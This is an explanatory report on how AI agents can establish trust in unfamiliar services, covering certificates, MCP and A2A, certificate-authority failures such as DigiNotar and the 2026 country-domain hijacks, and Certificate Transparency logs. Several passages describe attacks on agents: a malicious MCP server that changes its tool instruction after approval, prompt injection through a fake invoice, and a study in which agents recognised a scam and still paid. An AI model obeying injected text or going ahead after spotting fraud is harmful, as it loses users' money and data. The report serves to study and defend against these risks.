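# Roots of trust for AI agents dealing with unfamiliar services

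## What an AI agent must decide when it meets an unfamiliar service

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on someone's behalf. Most agents today consist of a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. Such agents buy goods, book travel, install software and pass work to other agents, sometimes with no person approving individual steps. Many of the services they use are new to them. To rely on an unfamiliar service sensibly, an agent needs evidence about it, usually credentials, which are only as reliable as their issuers. Trust in those issuers ultimately depends on a key, a list or an institution that the agent's software accepts without further proof, which engineers call a root of trust.

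Suppose a company's payment agent is told to wire $50,000 to a supplier and has to deal with the supplier's invoicing agent, which it has never met. The invoicing agent presents a web address with a valid certificate, the credential behind the padlock in a browser. The address may well belong to the supplier, but the payment agent can't tell from the certificate whether it belongs instead to someone who registered a similar-looking domain name and got a valid certificate for that name. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a naming system for agents, gives this example. It was submitted as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards but has not adopted this proposal.

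### Four questions inside the word "trust"

Should the payment agent trust the invoicing agent? The word covers at least four questions, and they can have different answers:

1. Who controls this endpoint, meaning the network address at the other end of the connection?
2. Which legal entity, a person or a company, stands behind it?
3. Will it behave well?
4. Can anyone later prove what happened?

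The impostor easily passes the first question because it does control the look-alike domain it registered, and the certificate correctly records that. The payment agent needs the name of the company, but the most common type of certificate doesn't provide it because the issuer checks only control of the domain. Some certificates also name a verified organisation, but operators rarely use them for endpoints that only programs visit, according to Courtney and colleagues.

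Even if the invoicing agent does belong to the supplier, the supplier may bill for goods it never shipped, or a thief may be operating its systems. Courtney and colleagues add a failure that is harder to notice, in which a supplier passes a security audit and then replaces the model behind its agent. The certificate remains valid and the address stays the same, but the audited software is no longer running. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across company boundaries, addresses this by requiring that outsiders can check which model and prompt are running, since behaviour depends on both. It also requires that every action can be traced afterwards to an identity and a model.

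That last requirement belongs to the fourth question, which matters after payment. If the supplier denies sending the invoice, the paying company's own records are weak evidence, because the company could have edited them. An invoice with the supplier's digital signature is much stronger evidence, but it proves only that someone holding the supplier's key approved the invoice, not that any goods arrived.

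The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), an organisation that vets services which handle personal data, has complained that people badly confuse these questions. DTI's *What–or whom–do you trust?* argues that the critical target is usually the legal entity and only rarely the agent, because an entity has policies that someone can review and is legally responsible for what its software does. This seems right but incomplete for the $50,000. Nobody can recover money from an agent, but DTI is mainly concerned with personal data, where a written policy settles a good deal, whereas an invoice in an honest company's name can still be fake.

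### Keys, signatures and the point where proof stops

The tools that answer the first question, and part of the fourth, rest on two pieces of mathematics.

A hash function turns any input, from a one-line message to a whole film, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one digit of a bank account number gives an output that looks unrelated. There is no publicly known practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output (plain guessing would take around 2^128 attempts), so two parties whose documents have the same hash can be confident that the documents are identical.

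The other is the key pair, two linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. Computing the private key from the public one is infeasible. To sign an invoice m, the supplier's software computes the hash H(m) and combines it with the private key sk to get a signature s = Sign(sk, H(m)). Anyone with the public key pk can then run Verify(pk, H(m), s), which returns "yes" only if the matching private key produced s from exactly that hash. If a thief alters the account number in transit, the hash changes and the check fails. But a thief who steals the private key can sign fake invoices that pass the check. The signature shows only which key signed the invoice, so linking that key to a company requires other evidence.

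The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a domain name, such as a supplier's web address, into the numeric address of a machine. Anyone can rent an unused name, including one that differs by a hyphen from somebody else's. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. The signer is normally a certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures browsers and other software accept. When the payment agent connects, the server sends its certificate and then signs some fresh data, which shows that it holds the matching private key and has not just copied the certificate from elsewhere. The party that acts on the result is called the relying party. Here that is the payment agent, or more exactly the software it runs on.

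But the certificate is only a signed statement. To check it, the relying party needs the certificate authority's public key and some reason to think that key is genuine. A second certificate can confirm the first signer's key, and a third can confirm the second's, but the chain cannot go on forever. A circle doesn't help either, because keys that only certify one another give an outsider no reason to believe any of them. The chain has to end at a root of trust, which is something the relying party already holds and accepts without proof. Every scheme for proving identity has at least one.

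A root accepted without proof can still be accepted for a reason. A browser maker, for example, may have studied an authority's audits for months before adding its key. Such reasons are not mathematical, so someone has to weigh them, and with agents it can be hard to tell who did. In the Agent Name Service proposal, as Courtney and colleagues describe it, the developer toolkit installs a private authority's root certificate on the agent's behalf. A developer who adopts the toolkit has therefore also accepted that root, perhaps without noticing.

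In the invoice case, a contract between the two companies can serve as a simpler root of trust than any of these. It probably gives the supplier's domain name and bank details. Software that compares the invoicing agent's address with the contract will reject the look-alike even if its certificate is valid. This check doesn't help with a supplier that has no contract with the company, and it fails if an impostor has already persuaded someone to change the details on file.

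### How agents reach services

Some agents operate a web browser, reading pages as text or screenshots and clicking buttons. Others call application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of requests that a service accepts from programs. Browsers and APIs are both older than agents. Two newer protocols were designed for language models.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects a model to outside tools. To offer currency conversion, for example, a company runs an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools with a plain-language description of each. The application that contains the model, called the host, opens a separate client for each server. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, the client sends the request, and the answer enters the model's context, the text it works from.

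The host is responsible for security and controls permissions, consent and security policy, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out. The specification states that developers should treat a server's descriptions of its own tools as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This advice is sound, but it assumes that the host already knows which servers are trusted. The specification also states that the Model Context Protocol itself "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

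In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) found in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that linking a session to an identity was optional and that many implementations had no authentication. A server could also change what it did after a user had approved it, often without a new request for approval. In one demonstration the NSA recounts, researchers connected a malicious server to a system that also had a legitimate WhatsApp tool. The server showed a harmless instruction at installation, when a check would have found nothing wrong, but switched to a malicious one after its second use. The system then exposed the user's messages.

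Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is a protocol for handing work from one agent to another. More than 150 organisations support it. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file at a fixed path on its domain that lists its skills, its addresses and how to log in. The client agent fetches the card, picks an address it can use and sends a message. The other agent may answer directly or open a task, which passes through named states such as "working" and "input required" until it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The client can see the card, the states and the results, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. The protocol assumes this opacity from the start (Ghumare 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

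In the invoice case, the card would not help much, because the payment agent would fetch it from the impostor's domain and get the impostor's card. The card can be signed, but a valid signature shows only who signed it and that the card is intact. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, warns that a valid signature does not prove the agent safe or reliable. The client still needs its own list of signers to accept. MCP and A2A both standardise how the parties communicate, but neither establishes whether the other side deserves trust.

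Existing login systems do not solve this problem either, because the "sign in with" arrangements that let one organisation accept another's users assume a stable human identity and an existing relationship between the organisations. Agents break these assumptions when they create helper agents on demand. One action may also cross four or five organisational boundaries, so no single organisation can verify the whole chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the components of a solution exist but nobody has yet combined them into a workable specification.

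Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, and found mostly internal assistants and tightly restricted customer-service agents. Few companies were letting agents deal with unfamiliar parties. Consumers and programmers were less cautious. The open-source agent OpenClaw could check in to flights and manage accounts on the open web with no register of acceptable services, and coding agents were calling outside APIs that nobody had vetted. Card networks have also begun to support purchases by agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase, but the agent needs separate evidence that the merchant is who it seems to be.

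Reid and colleagues describe trust between strangers with no common rules as "verified or absent". Inside one company, trust can rest on knowing where each agent came from, and on a shared platform, the owner can vouch for the members. The payment agent can't rely on either of these.

### What changes when a program decides

People pay fake invoices too, so an agent should be compared with an ordinary clerk, not a perfect one. But much of the protection around payments depends on clerks being slow, because a doubtful payment can wait until someone has phoned the supplier. An agent can finish the transaction before any person knows it has started. Outside warnings also lag. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind several browsers' warnings, flags fewer than one in five phishing sites and takes 4.5 days on average.

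A company may run thousands of copies of one agent, all with the same model and instructions, so a trick that works on one will probably work on many of the others. A fraudster who can rent the same model can also rehearse the trick beforehand. People fall for roughly 9% to 20% of simulated phishing messages. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that language-model email agents failed more than 97% of the time under the worst configurations found in a deliberate search. That figure doesn't estimate ordinary performance, but it shows how much an agent's failure rate can depend on a few lines of instructions that every copy shares.

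A clerk will often stop when a familiar supplier suddenly wants its money sent to a private individual, even if no rule requires it. Agents seem to lack a dependable equivalent of this surprise. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, each with a sign of the fraud before the final step, and gave agents ordinary errands to run on them. Depending on the model, the agents completed the payment or other harmful action on 11% to 35% of the sites. In 45% of those failures, the agent had named a specific risk and went ahead anyway. The same agents recognised 97% of the scams when asked directly whether a site was one.

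The agents could spot fraud when that was the task but often failed to act on it when the task was to buy something, so most of the failures did not come from a lack of knowledge. Agents that voiced a concern and still proceeded usually cited the user's request as their reason, in effect treating "book this flat" as permission to accept whatever terms the site imposed. They were far more careful with secrets than with money, proceeding in 28% of scams that asked for a payment but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. This is a reason for concern about the $50,000. The findings are limited because the study had no human comparison group and several of the six models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, are among the smaller ones in their makers' ranges.

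The last difference is that a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's web page as text in the same context, and it can mistake one for the other. This has no close parallel in a clerk's work. Planting instructions to exploit this weakness is called prompt injection. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes how such inputs can lead a model to disregard its original instructions and leak data or misuse its tools. For example, an impostor's invoice might state that the finance department has already verified the new bank account. A clerk could believe this too, but the agent may mistake it for an instruction from its own company.

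Code that checks a signature does not have this weakness, because Verify returns "yes" or "no" whatever text the invoice contains. It can establish that the holder of a certain key signed the invoice, but not that the supplier is honest or the bill is fair. Those are matters of judgement, and if the model judges them after reading the invoice, the impostor has had a chance to influence the result.

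## How certificate authorities vouch for websites and how they fail

When the payment agent connects to a new address, a certificate authority is often the only outside party that has already checked anything about it. Several dozen authorities, some of them companies and some run by governments, sign the certificates that browsers accept. Their checks are mostly automatic and quite narrow. An attacker can get a valid certificate for somebody else's name by breaking into an authority, as happened in the Netherlands in 2011, or by deceiving one that does its job correctly, as happened in autumn 2026.

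### How a website gets a certificate

The supplier's server first creates a key pair. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to a certificate authority, along with the domain name the certificate should carry. The authority then checks whether the applicant controls that domain, a step known as domain validation. Usually it generates a random value and asks the applicant to publish it somewhere that only the domain's operator should be able to change, such as a text record in the DNS or a file at a fixed path on the website. If the authority finds the value there, the applicant passes. Software can do all of this in seconds without human supervision.

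The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* list the permitted methods for checking that an applicant controls a domain. The Forum, a voluntary organisation of certificate authorities and makers of browsers and similar software, has repeatedly tightened these methods. Since March 2025, authorities have had to confirm the result of each check from several places on the network, because an attacker who can divert traffic near one of them may not be able to divert it near the others. A DNS record can support a "wildcard" certificate, which covers every address under the domain, whereas a file on a website counts only for that website's exact name.

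Older methods relied on a phone call, an email or a letter to the domain's listed contact. Contact records go stale, and attackers have found ways to exploit them. Google's *HTTPS certificate industry phasing out less secure domain validation methods* describes a plan to retire 11 of these methods by March 2028.

To issue a certificate that also names a company, the authority must confirm the company's identity and address through a government register, a reliable database, a site visit or a formal letter. It does not check these details for the usual certificate, such as the impostor's.

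Once the applicant passes, the authority puts the domain name, the public key, a serial number and the start and end dates into a certificate and signs it with an intermediate key. The authority's root key, which browsers hold on file, is too valuable to leave connected to a network, so the authority keeps it offline and uses it only occasionally, to sign an intermediate certificate for the intermediate key. If someone steals the intermediate key, the authority can cancel the intermediate certificate and issue a new one, and browser makers don't have to replace the root.

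### How software checks it

When the payment agent connects, the server sends its own certificate and the intermediate one. The agent's software should then run five checks:

1. Chain: the intermediate's public key must verify the signature on the server's certificate, and the root's public key must verify the signature on the intermediate.
2. Name: the domain in the certificate must match the one the agent meant to reach.
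3. Dates: today must fall between the start date and the end date.
4. Revocation: the authority must not have cancelled the certificate early, for instance because a thief took the private key.
5. Root store: the root at the top of the chain must be on the software's list of accepted authorities.

Revocation is the weakest of the five in practice. An authority can publish a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, or it can run a server that reports the status of one certificate at a time through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). An OCSP query slows the connection and reveals to the authority which site someone is visiting. If no answer arrives, many programs connect anyway, so an attacker who controls the connection can block the query and keep using a revoked certificate. In March 2024 the Forum made OCSP optional and the lists mandatory.

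It has also decided to make certificates expire sooner, so that less depends on revocation. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, studied cases in which an outsider, such as a domain's previous owner, still holds the key to a valid certificate for it. They estimated that cutting the maximum lifetime from 398 days, the limit at the time, to 90 would reduce such access by 75%. The Forum's schedule goes further, and it also shortens the period for which an authority may reuse an old domain check:

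| From | Longest validity of a certificate | Longest reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

### Why one weak authority is enough

With few exceptions, an authority in the root store can sign a certificate for any domain. The agent's software doesn't check whether the supplier normally uses that authority, so the supplier can't protect itself just by choosing a careful one. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how an authority called Fina CA issued, without permission, twelve certificates for the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service over 18 months. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused them.

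Suppose that each authority has a probability p of failing badly in a given year and that the failures are independent. The chance that all n authorities get through the year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 70 organisations has an independent 0.2% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.998^70, or about 13%. These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has a reliable figure for the failure rate. At that rate, a serious failure would occur somewhere in the group about every seven years, even though each organisation would fail on average only once in 500 years.

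Authorities vary in quality, and an attacker can look for the worst. If 69 of them had a yearly risk of 0.1% and the last had a risk of 5%, the total yearly risk would be about 11%, compared with less than 7% without the weak one. An operator could reduce n by letting its agent accept only ten authorities. At p = 0.2%, the yearly risk would fall to about 2%, but the agent would refuse every honest service that uses one of the other sixty.

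Domain owners can partly protect themselves by publishing a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record in the DNS, which names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. Since 2017, every authority has had to check for this record before issuing a certificate. Few owners use this or similar measures, according to APNIC's *Web PKI* (2024). A CAA record also works only if the authority obeys it, and an intruder who controls an authority's servers has no reason to.

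### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It issued website certificates, certificates for government services such as vehicle registration, and electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. The security firm Fox-IT investigated its collapse, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives the full account.

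On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into two of DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software with known flaws. A password stored on one of them gave access to a database server in the office network. From there the intruder moved further into the network and on 1 July reached the machines that issued certificates. These were in a locked room behind a hand scanner, which did not protect them from access over the network. They also shared one Windows domain, so a single administrator's login gave access to them all. Prins reported in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (2011) that the login's password was easy to guess by brute force. The intruder eventually controlled all eight certificate servers.

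DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware module that never released them in readable form, but the intruder could use the keys without stealing them. Once an employee's smartcard had activated a key, the module would sign what a certificate server sent it, and several keys appear to have been active permanently. The intruder produced the first rogue certificate on 10 July, after a week of experiments. By 20 July there were at least 531, for names that included google.com, skype.com, www.cia.gov and several rival certificate authorities.

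DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that had stopped working. The test flagged certificates that were not in the office records. The company revoked the ones it could find but missed a wildcard certificate for google.com. It also hired a security firm, and by the end of the month it believed the incident was over.

From 4 August someone used that certificate on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran. The attacker probably planted false DNS answers, so that a browser trying to reach Google connected to the attacker's machine, which then presented a valid certificate. The best measure of the damage came from DigiNotar's own OCSP server, which many victims' browsers had queried about the certificate. It had returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95% of the queries came from Iran, and most of a sample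 of the rest came from relay services that hide a user's location. The number of people affected is uncertain, since several people can share an address and some older browsers never sent these queries. The attacker could probably read victims' email and use it to reset their passwords on other sites.

The "good" answers followed the standard of the time, which let a server give that answer for any serial number that had not been revoked, including one it had no record of. The Forum changed this rule the following year.

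An Iranian user exposed the attack on 28 August by asking on a Google help forum why Chrome was refusing to open Gmail. Chrome contained a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites should use, a technique called pinning, and the rogue certificate didn't match. Browsers without such a list would have accepted the certificate. Pinning worked here because Google both made the browser and ran the website. It would not help a payment agent dealing with an unfamiliar supplier, because nobody could have given the agent the right key in advance.

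DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, seven weeks after its creation. Even under the 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes planned for 2029, it would have expired only three days earlier. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still had the company in their root stores removed it. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

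Rejecting every DigiNotar certificate was reasonable because the company could not determine which ones it had issued. The intruder controlled the servers that held its logs and had deleted or altered records there. The logs also recorded the names on certificates but not the serial numbers needed to revoke them. Of the 531 rogue certificates in the logs, investigators recovered 333 and knew only the names on the other 198. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Some of these may have come from software errors, but one, which survived only in a deleted file, belonged to the Google certificate used in Iran.

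Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not rule out that the intruder had copied the databases, issued more certificates and then restored the copies, leaving no trace. The servers might also have produced duplicates of genuine certificates, with the same serial numbers and dates but a different key, so even a certificate dated before the break-in was no longer reliable. On 1 September, following Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar stopped trying to list the bad certificates and set its server to return "revoked" for any certificate not on a list of known good ones. The investigators could clear only one of DigiNotar's certificate authorities, used for retail payments, because its smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout.

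The intruder left a boastful message in a script on one server. Investigators had found the same phrase after a break-in at another authority, Comodo, in March 2011. One capable attacker can break into several authorities, so their failures are not always independent, although the simple formula assumes they are.

### The country-domain hijacks of 2026

In September 2026 attackers obtained certificates for Google's domain names without breaking into any certificate authority. They targeted the country domains .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). Each has a registry that keeps the master DNS records for all names with that ending. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes how the attackers compromised the country domains, changed those records and then applied for certificates.

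An authority that received such an application would set its usual challenge, and the attackers could publish the right answer because they controlled the DNS. The authority then correctly certified that the applicant controlled the domain at that moment. Checking from several places on the network doesn't help, since the false records look the same from everywhere. Google had no reason to think the authorities had done anything wrong.

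The Australian publication iTnews counted 32 unauthorised certificates by comparing public records with Chrome's list of blocked certificates, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. Attackers got them on three days between 22 and 27 September, and in each country domain they got most of them within about 90 minutes. The certificates included ones for google.com.gh, youtube.sl and google.as, according to Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*. The authorities revoked the Google certificates, most of them four to six days after issuing them.

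Google searched Certificate Transparency, the public logs where browsers require website certificates to be recorded, and found more victims, including well-known brands. It blocked those certificates in Chrome too, but warned that it might have missed some affected domains and that its blocking doesn't reliably protect people who use other software.

A CAA record could not have stopped the attackers either, because they could change it too, but it can help after the owner regains the domain. An authority may currently reuse a successful domain check for up to 200 days, so an attacker who passed once could still get a new certificate without another challenge. A restored CAA record blocks this if it names both the permitted authority and the owner's account there. Google recommended such a record, as Mascellino reported in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (2026).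 Not all authorities have to honour the account restriction until March 2027.

The weakness was well known. In November 2017, Cater pointed out in *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt* that Mozilla had just blocked a batch of certificates for names in Togo's country domain, including google.tg, with the comment "registry problems". The same thing seems to have happened again later, since wthayer asked Mozilla to block another certificate and attributed it to a compromise of .tg in *Add attacker-controlled google.tg certificates to OneCRL*.

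For the $50,000 invoice, this kind of failure is harder to guard against than a look-alike domain. If attackers have taken over the supplier's real domain, the address matches the one in the contract and the certificate is valid, so the payment agent would need other evidence, such as bank details already on file.

### Who disciplines the authorities

The Forum writes the Baseline Requirements but can't punish anyone for breaking them. *What are the Baseline Requirements?*, published by the certificate authority Sectigo, describes the Forum as a voluntary body "with no enforcement power". By their own terms, the requirements bind authorities only once software makers adopt and enforce them.

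That enforcement comes from root programmes, the teams at Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft that decide which authorities belong in their root stores. To stay, an authority must pass regular audits and report its mistakes publicly. The harshest penalty is removal, which can end a company's website certificate business because few sites will pay for a certificate that sets off a full-page warning.

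Google used this sanction in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites repeated failures to follow the rules, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress after public incident reports. It mentions no break-in or victims, so neither case resembled DigiNotar's. Chrome's policy requires each authority's value to users to exceed the risk of continuing to trust it, and Google concluded that these two no longer met that requirement.

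Google announced the decision on 30 May and applied it to certificates issued after 31 July. Older certificates worked until they expired, so existing websites had time to switch authorities. Chrome determines a certificate's age from the earliest timestamp a public log gave it. An authority could backdate the certificate itself, but it would need a log operator's help to fake this timestamp. Browsers could not phase out DigiNotar this gradually because nobody could trust the dates on its certificates.

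The obvious criticism is that a few unelected browser makers have become the web's real root of trust. The certificates affected by Google's decision in 2025 included ones issued in the name of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, so an American company was deciding whether to trust certificates bearing a foreign government's name. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it is judging its competitors.

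Certificate authorities have complained about this for years. On a CA/Browser Forum call on 25 January 2018, Google said it would act against two weak methods of domain validation, according to the Forum's published minutes. A member asked why the Forum should vote at all if Google was going to drop them anyway. Google's representative replied that the company's first commitment was to its users' security, but that it was interested in solutions shared with other software makers. Eleven days later, the Forum voted to remove both methods.

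Others have accused the browser makers of being too lenient. Schneier (2022), in *An Untrustworthy TLS Certificate in Browsers*, called some of the accepted authorities "really sketchy" and pointed to reporting on TrustCor, an authority whose Panamanian records listed the same officers as those of a spyware maker. The main browsers had accepted TrustCor, and Mozilla and Microsoft dropped it only after the story appeared.

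In the browser makers' defence, they have enforced standards when no one else could. A vote in the Forum changes little unless someone will reject certificates that break the rule, and only the makers of software that relies on certificates can do that. Their power is also somewhat limited, because a business can restore a removed authority on its own machines, and Google explains how. The defence seems stronger than the criticism on the evidence of the past 15 years, at least for security. But it depends on browser makers looking after their own users, and Chrome's test for keeping an authority counts only the value and risk to people who use Chrome.

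## How public logs expose bad certificates

Browser makers can punish a certificate authority only for mistakes that somebody notices, and noticing them used to depend on luck. According to Durumeric's *Trust and Transparency*, bad certificates in those years were found through Google's web crawls, internet scans and user reports. User reports exposed DigiNotar's bad certificate for Google.

Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency (CT) to make the discovery of bad certificates more reliable. A browser that enforces CT rejects a certificate unless it comes with evidence that someone, usually the issuer, submitted it to public logs. The owner of a domain, or a service working for the owner, checks the logs for certificates the owner never requested. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) set out the first version, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*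 (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) revised it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published both as experimental protocols.

Whoever keeps an ordinary public list could quietly delete an entry, so CT logs store their entries in a Merkle tree. This structure of hashes lets outsiders detect deletions and changes without downloading the whole log.

### How a Merkle tree works

In a log with eight entries, for example, the log's software hashes each entry separately, which gives eight leaf hashes, L1 to L8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this step to get two hashes and then one, the root.

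```
                     root
                /            \
          N1234                N5678
         /     \              /     \
      N12       N34        N56       N78
      / \       / \        / \       / \
    L1   L2   L3   L4    L5   L6   L7   L8
```

With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the rules are:

L3 = H(0x00 ‖ entry 3)

N34 = H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)

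The first byte is 0x00 for a leaf and 0x01 for every other node. Without this difference, an attacker could join the hashes N12 and N34 and present the result as a single log entry. That entry's hash would be N1234, so the same root would fit two different logs.

Changing any entry changes its leaf hash and every hash above it, up to the root. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time to produce a checkpoint, which older documents call a signed tree head. The checkpoint commits the operator to the log's entire contents in a few dozen bytes plus a signature.

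Now suppose the supplier wants to show that its certificate is the third entry. The inclusion proof consists of three hashes: L4, N12 and N5678. The person checking it computes L3 from the certificate and then works upwards:

1. L3 and L4 give N34.
2. N12 and N34 give N1234.
3. N1234 and N5678 give the root.

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the certificate is in the log. To fake a proof for a missing entry, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible with SHA-256.

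In a log of n entries, an inclusion proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up to a whole number. For a billion entries, log₂ n is about 29.9, so the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Doubling the log to two billion entries adds one hash.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log only adds to an older one. Someone who saved the root when the log had four entries already has N1234. When the log reaches eight entries, the proof is a single hash, N5678. The checker hashes N1234 and N5678 together and compares the result with the new root. If the operator has altered or removed one of the first four entries since then, the two won't match.

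The proof in that case is unusually short because four is a power of two. Going from three entries to eight takes four hashes: L3, L4, N12 and N5678. The checker rebuilds the old root from N12 and L3 to confirm that the proof starts from the right log, then builds the new root from all four hashes. A consistency proof has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes.

### A certificate's path through the logs

In CT as browsers enforce it today, the supplier's certificate goes through these steps:

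1. Before issuing the certificate, the authority usually sends several logs a signed preview of it, known as a precertificate. It has the same contents as the real one plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. Each log checks that the signatures lead back to an authority it accepts. This keeps out spam and identifies the issuer. The log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is the operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. A common limit is 24 hours.
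3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the supplier.
4. When a browser connects to the supplier's server, it checks the signature on each timestamp using the log's public key, which it already holds. The main browser policies require timestamps from at least two logs.
5. Meanwhile each log adds the entry to its tree and publishes a new checkpoint.
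6. A monitor downloads the new entries, confirms that they produce the new root and searches them for the domains it watches. If it finds a certificate that the supplier doesn't recognise, it alerts the supplier.
7. The supplier asks the authority to revoke the certificate. If the authority refuses, the supplier can complain to the browser makers.

In step 4, the browser checks the log operator's promise to add the certificate to the log. It normally sees no inclusion proof, and the entry may not be in the log at that moment. The designers accepted this so that authorities could issue certificates without waiting for the log's tree to be updated, and browsers could connect without waiting for a log to respond. Somebody else has to check later that the operator kept the promise. Chrome runs a separate auditor that does this for its users.

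The promise leaves a period when nobody can see a bad certificate. In their 2021 revision, Laurie and colleagues put this period at up to twice the merge delay, because a log may add an entry at the last moment and may also hand out a checkpoint that is already one merge delay old. With a 24-hour merge delay, an attacker could have two days. The country-domain hijackers got most of their certificates in far less time.

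Even when logging works as intended, it doesn't prevent or detect bad certificates. The logs' software checks who signed a certificate, not whether the domain's owner asked for it. The hijackers' certificates for Google's domains were logged with valid timestamps, and an impostor's certificate for a look-alike domain is logged the same way. For the payment agent, a timestamp means only that the supplier has had, or will soon have, a chance to notice a certificate in its name. The supplier may not have looked, and the authority may have declined to act.

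CT does provide evidence against an authority that issues a bad certificate. The authority signs the precertificate, and the 2013 rules treat wrongly issuing a precertificate as equal to wrongly issuing a certificate, so the authority can't excuse itself by saying that it never issued the final one. A browser maker deciding whether to remove an authority can also look up its certificates in the logs, whereas DigiNotar's investigators had to reconstruct them from records that the intruder had altered.

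Browser makers phased in the logging requirement. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) reports that Chrome first applied it in 2015, to new certificates of the most strictly checked kind, which name a verified organisation. Chrome extended the rule to all certificates issued after April 2018, and Apple followed that October. The logs Google tracks grew from about 3 billion entries to more than 7.5 billion during 2019, partly because each certificate goes into several logs.

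Korzhitskii and Carlsson found that only five operators ran all the logs trusted by Chrome or Apple in late 2019: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt. Four of the five also issue certificates, either directly or through a sister company.

Logs are also hard to run. An ordinary database can recover from a crash by restoring yesterday's copy, but a log restored this way loses entries its operator had already promised to publish. A corrupted entry is just as serious, because the operator can't correct it without changing a root that other people have saved. Durumeric calls the logs "untenably brittle" and says nobody can run one successfully, including Google and Cloudflare. That is too strong if it means that CT doesn't work, since browsers depend on it every day. But browser makers have had to drop logs for breaking the rules, which is one reason certificates carry timestamps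 from more than one log.

### Logs that show different contents to different people

Suppose an attacker controls a certificate authority and colludes with the log operators whose timestamps it needs. The operators sign timestamps for a false certificate in the supplier's name. They then create a split view by keeping two versions of each log, one with the false certificate and one without, and showing monitors only the second. Each version is a valid Merkle tree whose proofs all check out, so neither the victim nor the monitors see anything wrong.

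Clients that were shown different versions of a log would find out if they compared checkpoints. Because the operator signs each checkpoint, two from the same log that cannot both belong to one growing tree are proof that the operator cheated. In 2013 Laurie and colleagues planned for all clients, including browsers, to "gossip", or exchange checkpoints with one another. A separate document was to explain how.

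Eight years later, the revised version still left gossip undefined, calling it an area of research. It warned that each log must therefore be treated as a trusted third party, which is awkward for a system meant to reduce the need for trust.

Privacy was a large part of the difficulty with gossip. A browser receives timestamps, not checkpoints, so it has nothing to compare until it asks the log for an inclusion proof. That request reveals to the log's operator which website the user is visiting. Sharing timestamps with other parties reveals similar information, and a dishonest log could track users by giving each one a slightly different signature. Gossip also needs a channel between strangers' browsers, and an attacker who controls the victim's connection might block it. Requiring timestamps from several logs was easier. It doesn't rule out a split view, but it forces the attacker to corrupt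 more operators.

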